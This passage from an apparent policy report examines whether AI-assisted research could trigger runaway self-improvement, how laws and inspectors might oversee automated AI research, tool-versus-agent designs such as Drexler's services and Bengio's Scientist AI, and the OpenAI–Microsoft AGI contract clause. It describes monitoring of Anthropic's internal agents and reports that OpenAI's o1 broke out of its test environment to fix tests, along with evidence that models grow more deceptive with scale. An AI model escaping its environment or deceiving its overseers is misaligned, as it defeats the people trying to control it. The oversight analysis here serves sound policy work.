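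To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time. This is much weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appears, because the moments were chosen for the human's mistakes. On 127 moments when the human had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

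### Whether the loop sustains itself

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that staff really produced four times as much. It quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one observed, which would mean making researchers roughly 40 times faster. The essay guesses that making them about five times faster would be enough, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. By the lower estimates, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling its pace. It seems more likely that the staff overestimated their gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, similarly points to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such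 surveys.

AI progress has accelerated, but the acceleration began too early for coding agents to have caused it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic launched Claude Code. That was roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers began using more reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview looked like a further jump, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that it is a single data point and may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

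Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the loop is. In simplified notation, AI progress accelerates by itself if

$$r \times p \times q > 1$$

The return to research, $r$, is how fast algorithms become more efficient relative to how fast research effort grows. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capabilities with less computation. Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments and AI agents. $p$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's index. $q$ is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

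They estimate that efficiency and effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so $r$ is about 1. Earlier studies of computing power and capabilities suggest that $q$ is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if $p$ is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that $p$ has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents.

Suppose a company makes its algorithms twice as efficient. Its next model gains about 4.5 points on the index, and at 9 per cent a point this raises research effort by roughly half. But with $r$ at 1, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. AI supplies part of that increase, and the company has to get the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

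This is only partly reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think that $p$ has been rising. The result is also sensitive to $r$. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Putting 1.2 into the formula gives about 0.7, which is below the threshold, but 1.9 gives about 1.1, which is above it. But if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true value of $p$ is below 9 per cent.

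Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, focus mostly on what happens after full automation. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI can't improve a step that accounts for half the cost of training, making the other half free would at most double efficiency. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Computing power for experiments may be a harder limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether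 experiments need to grow that much.

Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities may be the part of their paper that matters most for definitions. The loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms, so it could accelerate while the ability to do most economically useful work lagged behind. Progress already shows some signs of unevenness. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but none on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools.

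*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a similar view of where the danger starts. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic, and argues that self-amplification begins when the whole research system crosses a stability boundary, whatever the model's level of intelligence. The paper adds that evaluations don't yet show how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

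The evidence supports calling coding ability a precursor. It already contributes materially to AI research, and no developer has shown how to sell the commercially useful part without the part that helps its own researchers. The evidence for a runaway loop is much weaker.

### Regulating the use instead of the tool

Even if the ability to do AI research can't be removed from coding assistants, a law could distinguish between uses. Anyone could buy a coding assistant, but the leading developers would have to report their own large-scale automated AI research, submit it to supervision or get permission for it.

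This has advantages over a rule about the model. The law wouldn't affect a shop that uses an assistant to repair its website, and inspectors would have only a few companies to visit. The law could also apply before a model's release, which is when the research happens. OpenAI itself thinks companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Chan and colleagues propose much of what such a law would contain. Policymakers could require standard reports on AI R&D, place independent auditors inside companies, limit how far capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular AI R&D workloads in data centres. They compare this auditing to the supervision of American nuclear plants and banks. The stricter rules would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI R&D or exceed some threshold of ability at it.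 Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector would want to know how the company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI agents. A rapid shift towards agents would be a warning. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on agents for research, although they quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They also ask for data on the growth in algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking capital's share of AI R&D spending, because replacing researchers with machines would raise it.

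Spending shows the scale of the work but not its content. To see what the agents are doing, an inspector would need their records, which are far too numerous for people to read. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Those systems look for dangerous behaviour, which doesn't include improving a training algorithm as instructed. To find that kind of work, the inspector would need a different classifier, probably an AI one, and a way to check it without relying on the company.

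The inspector would also have to look at the company's research as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI had good reason to use idle chips, and another company would do the same. A rule that restricted only the most capable model might therefore slow work on that model but barely change the total amount of automated research.

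### Where software work ends and AI research begins

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This clearly includes redesigning how a language model learns, for example, and excludes fixing the button that exports a customer's invoices.

The difficult cases are in between. An agent that makes a widely used mathematical library faster helps weather forecasters as well as AI developers. One that repairs a data centre's network may be speeding up a training run or just keeping a chatbot online. The software around a model can also matter a great deal, as when the adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning raised its scores on ARC-AGI-3. A definition that included every job that indirectly helps AI development would be far too broad, while one limited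 to forming hypotheses and choosing experiments would exclude most of what agents currently contribute.

A purpose test, based on why the company ran the job, would fit the ordinary meaning of "research" better. But the code may not reveal that purpose, and a company could describe a training improvement as routine maintenance. Companies may also honestly disagree about cases like the network repair.

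A law triggered only at AL5 would also exempt a company where agents did everything except approve the weekly plan. Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if people still set the direction, because each person would steer far more work. METR thinks Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Starting at AL4 would be safer, but the difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directs the work. The company would hold the records of that work and have a motive to overstate its supervision.

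A legal presumption may work better than a precise definition of AI research. Above a certain amount of computing power, the law could treat all agent work in a leading developer's research organisation as AI research unless the company showed otherwise. This would cover some ordinary maintenance, but only at a few rich companies, which could afford to show which work was exempt. The presumption would be harder to apply to a smaller company that bought a coding assistant and used it to improve its own models on rented chips. The assistant's seller might not be able to distinguish that customer from other software firms, so an inspector would have to start with the company renting out the chips.

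## Designs for useful AI without a general autonomous agent

Some researchers would rather change what developers build than regulate how companies use it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants developers to avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expects general ability to come from many limited services. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

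These designs limit how far an AI acts on its own but keep most of its intelligence. Their success depends on how much useful work such a system can do and how easily somebody could add the missing autonomy.

### Aguirre's three properties

In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

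Aguirre says that only people currently have all three properties at a high level, and that a machine with all three could replace people instead of helping them. He sets the bar for "full" AGI at the level of top experts in essentially all cognitive work, which is close to what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. His rules apply to systems well below that bar and get stricter with each property a system has. The table lists the rules with examples, some from Aguirre and some that this report classified using his criteria. A "safety case" is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

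| Strong in | Before training | Before release | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No requirements | No requirements | A simple voice assistant |
| One property | No requirements | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case | Chess engine, GPT-4 |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits | A chatbot that gives expert answers but can't act |
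| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and an off switch nobody can remove | Possibly a coding agent of 2026 |

A separate cap on computing power would prohibit the largest systems altogether.

Since licensing takes years to set up, Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. American law already treats some very hazardous materials, such as explosives, this way. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved auditor that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Courts award damages only after harm, but Aguirre hopes the prospect of paying them will push companies towards safer designs.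 He would also let judges halt dangerous work.

A chess engine is expert at one thing and does nothing else. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, so it would avoid the enhanced liability and stay under the usual rules for cars. If it drove as well as an expert, it would be strong in both autonomy and expertise. Aguirre notes that driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the real world, so even this narrow product may need some breadth.

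Other placements are harder to defend. Aguirre lists MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as strong in both generality and intelligence, presumably because one method learned many games. That rating would require its developer to register it with a national authority before training, which seems too broad a rule.

Coding agents are the most important case. Aguirre counts advanced coding assistants as acceptable "Tool AI", which was reasonable when models could manage only much shorter tasks than they can now. An agent that works by itself for many hours is highly autonomous, and the model inside it is highly general. Its developer could still argue that it is an expert only at programming, and so lacks the broad expertise that Aguirre requires of a general model. If the regulator disagreed, one of the most popular AI products would need approval before training.

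Aguirre admits in a note that pushing one property hard tends to increase the others. His arithmetic on reliability helps explain why. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a worker who is 97 per cent reliable at each step finishes it correctly about half the time. A worker who is 99 per cent reliable could manage nearly 70 steps with the same success rate. A developer who only wanted more accurate answers would therefore also make the model better at working alone. The ability to notice and repair mistakes, which the calculation leaves out, would allow even longer jobs.

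He suggests getting round this with models deliberately made bad at planning, or with question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Nobody has shown how to remove planning from a model without damaging much else, and many customers ask an assistant because they want to know what to do.

### From answering questions to taking actions

Turning a question-answering model into an agent takes little software. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, and prompts it for the next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the model's output marks the task as finished. This loop makes the model autonomous, even though the model still only responds to prompts.

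Under Aguirre's definitions, a system is strong in autonomy if someone can "easily" make it perform long tasks, and passive only if it stays very limited after modest modification. This closes the loophole for systems that are passive as released but easy to turn into agents. It also means that a chatbot may lose its exemption just by getting better, since GPT-4 qualified as passive largely because it made too many mistakes for anyone to trust it with a long task.

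Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route that the driver can reject. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI used in this way could be "extraordinarily useful" and much safer than an agent. He stressed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software. But that also makes it easy for anyone with access to the calculation to add code that carries out the action.

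*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes Karnofsky at length and argues that agents will displace tools for two reasons. One is economic. People slow the work down, and the incentive to remove them grows as the AI improves. If an AI takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five to approve it, removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better AI needs only half a minute, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

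People who work with an AI may also stop improving its results. In "advanced chess", where a human and an engine play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games. Chess is a favourable example for this argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A person who supervises the design of a school has to decide what makes a school good, and faster software won't settle that question.

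Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, or which experiment to run, learns more than one that has to use whatever data it is given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can learn to do nothing but answer.

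Gwern's argument shows less than it seems to. Some of his examples of "actions" happen inside a network, such as giving more weight to some words in a prompt than to others. Ordinary chatbots do that constantly without becoming autonomous in Aguirre's sense. AlphaGo did benefit from acting, but it acted in a simulated game during training, and its owner could use the finished program just to suggest moves. The claim that an agent can match any tool concerns only performance. A buyer who had to pay for an agent's mistakes might still prefer the tool, and Aguirre's liability rules would create that cost. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

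A tool AI could recommend that its owner put it in charge. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all the owner's resources, and that the AI may be the most effective of them. The owner could refuse, but would have to accept a worse plan.

Products released since then fit the economic argument. Aguirre reports that companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent", and mentions OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which does multi-step research online. Coding agents also spread quickly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that companies build agents because their users want them.

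This is strong evidence of commercial pressure but weak evidence about what engineers could build. Companies have invested heavily in agents, and the law has not made them pay extra for autonomy, so sales can't show how well a tool would do with the same investment or under Aguirre's rules. Sales also don't show that people are unnecessary, since OpenAI's staff often had to step in during its agents' longer tasks.

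The If Anyone Builds It page claims that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training it to be effective also makes it behave more like an agent. Its evidence includes an incident where OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 must have been able to run commands to do this, so the incident shows what a model may do when given tools and is weaker evidence about a model that can only answer questions.

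### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from services that AI companies already sold, such as translation, image recognition and search. Each does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. Drexler thinks such services could become superintelligent without becoming anything like a person with plans.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system would benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, since a text can be about any of them, but its only job is to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it should use its computing power for translating and none for planning for the future. Drexler therefore restricts the system's task but not its knowledge, which makes his proposal easier to reconcile with current technology than the experiments in removing subjects from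 a model.

He also separates building a service from using it. Development services build the translator, test it and collect feedback from users, and customers receive a stable version that doesn't improve itself. The development services would also be AI systems with bounded tasks, such as interpreting a customer's request, suggesting a design or testing the result. If no existing service can do a job, the customer asks for a new one.

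In Drexler's design, general ability comes from a whole collection of AI services. He calls the design comprehensive AI services because it includes the service of developing new services. He thinks many definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. In his design, the development services do the learning, and each service they produce has only the competence its task requires. Together, the services could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could do, without any single system pursuing a goal of its own across all the fields they cover.

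Recursive self-improvement would still happen, because services that automate AI research would produce better algorithms, which developers would use in later services, including research services. Drexler expects this process could be fast and open-ended with relatively little human guidance, because it only produces better components. People would guide the applications more closely, since those affect the world.

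Drexler separates superintelligent performance from a superintelligent agent, but he doesn't try to separate everyday AI from superintelligence. Someone who wanted to prevent superintelligence would object to his development services for the same reason they would object to the fast-learning system that Goldfeder and colleagues want. However, a legal definition might not cover a collection of such services. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether a large collection is one intellect or something more like a company. A ban on any single system that outperforms people in nearly every field could also fail to cover it, because no single service would outperform people that broadly.

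Aguirre might require a licence for the coding agent, whereas Drexler regards agents as one class of product that provides services. He would be comfortable with an agent that had a definite job and limited resources, even if it worked for days.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

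Many tasks are hard to divide into separate services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. Modules could still work together if training shaped both the modules and the connections between them, but people might then be unable to say what each module did. Ngo points out that if such modules count as services, each lobe of the human brain could count as one too.

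He also expects services to merge, because people use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it is cheaper to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly. Events since 2019 have mostly supported him on this. The leading companies use one general model for conversation, mathematics, programming and translation. But they sell its work in bounded pieces, such as an answer to a question or a repair to a program, so their products still partly fit Drexler's picture.

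Even if companies built separate services, something would have to coordinate them. Ngo argues that the coordinator would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to manage long projects. If it pursued a goal, it could use all the other services to achieve it. He guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how well such a coordinator would compete with a unified one. Developers could settle this with a trial, though not with theoretical argument, by giving both designs the same budget and the same long, unfamiliar projects.

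The pressure to remove people applies here as well. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and it might give the combined system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, but Drexler's report argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Drexler's argument is stronger for rare, important decisions, because an executive can spend a day reviewing a merger without slowing the company much. However, the review may not protect anyone if the executive can't find flaws in the AI's advice.

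Ngo doubts that the arrangement would last. He thinks somebody will eventually be able to build a unified agent with unlimited goals, and that it would overtake the services because its parts would fit together better and it would try harder to improve itself. Drexler answers that security services could restrain such agents, even superintelligent ones. This requires the services to be built before the agents and governments to cooperate in using them, and Ngo has little confidence in global cooperation. Drexler also takes the danger seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

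### Bengio's system that only predicts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities, and they take account of the chance that any one theory is wrong. In standard notation,

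$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}) = \sum_{i} P(\text{theory}_i \mid \text{data}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{theory}_i)$$

The formula takes the probability that each theory gives to the answer, weights it by how well the data support that theory, and adds up the results.

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete an old database, and its owner has forbidden any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. The more likely theory, at 90 per cent, is that nobody uses the database, in which case the chance of harm is 1 per cent. The other theory, at 10 per cent, is that the payroll system depends on it, in which case the chance is 80 per cent. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 9 per cent, so the deletion is forbidden. A system that considered only the more likely theory would have put the chance at 1 per cent and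 allowed the deletion.

Bengio and colleagues contrast their proposed system with a language model that learns to imitate what people write, including their deceptions. Their system would try to explain why someone wrote a sentence, and one possible explanation is that the person was lying. It could also predict how a dishonest person or a dangerous AI would behave without behaving that way itself.

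Prediction can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage her supporters from voting, so a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that come true because people hear them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of what happens in the real world after a prediction. They would also ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. The correct probabilities would be the single best solution to its objective, and more computing power should bring the system closer to them. They argue that this reverses the usual pattern, citing evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when developers train them with more computing power.

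Scientist AI's designers say it could help scientists, check the actions of agents and help build superintelligence more safely. The third use makes it a precursor to superintelligence in their own plan, though they hope it will be a much safer one than an agent.

Bengio and colleagues say that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments. If two theories of a disease predict different results from the same blood test, the system can recommend that test, and a person can carry it out. This answers part of Gwern's argument about intelligence, because the system gets informative data without acting. The process is slower than an automated laboratory, so Gwern's economic argument still applies.

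The 2025 paper is a research plan, with no equations or finished system to support its case. In June of that year Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The central difficulty is that no computer can add up every possible theory of the world, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The promise of correct probabilities holds only as training approaches the ideal, but a guardrail has to work before then. It would also have to check many actions proposed by agents, and it would wrongly judge some of them safe. A convincing trial would measure how often the guardrail approves harmful actions unlike any in its training, and how much it slows the agent down.

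Companies already use simpler guardrails, such as the automatic monitor that checks Anthropic's internal agents. That monitor suggests that checking on a very large scale is affordable. It doesn't show whether a monitor with an explicit model of the world would catch more problems, or whether such a monitor would be more honest than the agents it checked.

The loop with tools is a problem for this design too. Imagining a world without the AI may keep the system from developing a hidden aim, but it doesn't stop a user from pursuing one openly. Such a user could list possible actions, ask how likely each is to make a company bankrupt, carry out the most promising and ask again. Scientist AI would then do the planning for a very capable agent. Aguirre's idea of a system that avoids questions about actions wouldn't help, because a guardrail has to predict what an agent's next step would cause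 to judge whether it is dangerous, and a planner needs the same prediction. The developer of Scientist AI would therefore have to control who could ask it questions and what they could do with the answers.

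## AGI as a contract term between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would end when AGI arrived. An engineer can define AGI to suit a proposed design, but the two companies needed a definition that would still work if they disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. They first left the decision to OpenAI, then reportedly set a profit threshold, then agreed on a panel of experts. In April 2026 they replaced most of these terms with dates.

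### Taking the definition apart

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, uses almost the same words, but according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular. The difference could matter because a large collection of services like Drexler's might meet the charter's definition even if no single service met the contract's.

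Neither text specifies how much autonomy counts as "highly autonomous." OpenAI's coding agents can work for hours, but people often have to step in. Lawyers for the two sides could disagree about whether that is a high degree of autonomy or supervised work.

"Outperform humans" could refer to the average adult, the average worker in each job or the best worker in each job. A system that does better accounts than most accountants, but worse than the top tenth, outperforms the average accountant but not the best. The definition also omits cost. A system that drafts better leases than a solicitor but costs ten times as much outperforms her on quality, but clients would be unlikely to use it.

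"Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers earning $30,000 each and 40 office workers earning $60,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual ones covers 40 per cent of the jobs but 57 per cent of the pay, so it is AGI if we count by pay but not if we count by jobs. The charter doesn't exclude manual work, so a system without a body might never qualify on some readings. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as covering only cognitive tasks and requiring AI to do them "as well or better than a human". Excluding manual work and accepting performance equal to a human's would both make the definition much easier to meet.

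The date of the comparison matters too. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, and a system gets less credit for being good at it. AGI could therefore become harder to reach as AI improves. A fixed list of 2018 jobs would prevent this, but it would give a system credit for work that people no longer pay for.

OpenAI has used looser wording elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) called AGI "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, includes a chess engine. Loose wording does little harm in a mission statement, but under the contract, ownership depended on what counted as AGI.

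### When OpenAI could decide

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void once OpenAI achieved AGI.

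OpenAI's board alone had the power to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. This made it clear who would decide. A vote also has a definite date, and the board could hold one without first working out what "most economically valuable work" means. But AGI then meant whatever the board said it was, and the board had a reason to declare it early. Fortune reports that people saw the power as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion.

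The clause could therefore influence negotiations without anyone declaring AGI. Even a declaration might not have settled the matter. American contract law generally requires a party to use this kind of discretion in good faith, so Microsoft could probably have challenged a suspiciously convenient declaration in court. The judge would then have had to consider the questions that the board's vote was supposed to avoid.

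### A threshold of $100 billion

The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to profits. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion. The report was based on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

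A profit threshold is a very strange definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. With the threshold in place, Microsoft would lose its rights only when the technology could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full, so OpenAI could no longer end those rights by declaring AGI prematurely. This protected the deal better than the charter's wording did.

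Profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. A narrow program that discovered a few very successful drugs might generate $100 billion in profit. If five companies built human-level AI in the same year and undercut one another, perhaps none of them would make that much. A superintelligence that its owner gave away would fail the profit test.

The threshold was also less precise than it looks, because the reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits. Applying it requires a forecast of sales and costs over some period, which the quoted passage doesn't specify. A product expected to make $10 billion a year in profit would meet the threshold over ten years but not over five. Counting only past profits, which an accountant can check, would remove the guesswork but might delay the answer until years after the system was built.

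### The expert panel

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent. OpenAI (2025) announced at the same time that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would also lose less from a declaration than before, because it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The table compares the published terms with those of the amendment six months later.

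| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
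| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other companies' clouds | Mostly barred until AGI | Allowed |

An expert panel has an advantage over a board vote because neither company judges its own case. The panel can also consider evidence that a profit figure leaves out. But the announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts or which definition they would apply. The charter's wording is ambiguous enough that two panels applying it could reasonably reach opposite answers. Applying the profit threshold would require financial analysis more than expertise in AI.

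OpenAI also kept control of the timing. The panel could verify a declaration of AGI but, as far as the announcement shows, could not start an inquiry itself, so AGI would not arrive under the contract unless OpenAI declared it, whatever its models could do. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI, since verification would end its payments, and Microsoft had a reason to object. In Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, the journalist Alex Heath writes that the arrangement "seemed like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

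The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI said only that the thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, but the companies could apply the limit while a model was still in training, long before a panel could examine the model.

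### Dates instead of AGI

On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had arrived were unchanged. The companies amended the agreement on 27 April, and OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Quartz (2026), citing CNBC's source, puts the rate at 20 per cent of revenue. It also notes that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether AGI has arrived before working out its obligations.

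Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. That seems right for the payments and the licence, but less certain for the confidential research methods. The April announcement doesn't mention those, so part of the clause may remain in the unpublished contract.

A fixed date is completely certain, but it has nothing to do with AGI. The companies accepted one because they cared more about other things. Heath thinks the freedom to buy computing power from other cloud companies, such as Amazon, mattered more to OpenAI than the definition of AGI. By the time people argued in September about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the amendment had taken effect, and no payment in the published terms depended on the answer. Under the October agreement, the same argument could have put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at risk.

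Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to the panel, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new statement of principles in April 2026 also put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had. But replacing the term doesn't remove the difficulty. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, plan to "define what that means" when they reach their 2028 goal of an automated researcher. A company can do that with its own target, but if a contract depended on it, the parties would face the same difficulty as in 2019.

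### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

In early 2024 Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company in a California state court, claiming that it had broken a "Founding Agreement" to develop AI for humanity's benefit. He also tried to use the limit on Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology, against OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reports that he described GPT-4 as the world's first AGI and said Microsoft now had it. If he was right, the licence did not cover GPT-4. OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

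The claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the charter's definition, because GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject but was hardly "highly autonomous". Musk's complaint described AGI as a general-purpose AI system, which fits GPT-4 much better. The writer M.G. Siegler recognized early, in *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, that a jury with little knowledge of the subject might have to decide what AGI means.

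Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026 in a federal court in Oakland. The court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw, describes a dispute over Musk's donations to OpenAI and Microsoft's later investments in its for-profit ventures. The Information reports that AGI was "ever-present" at the trial because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but that the lawyers hardly discussed it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. She said the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

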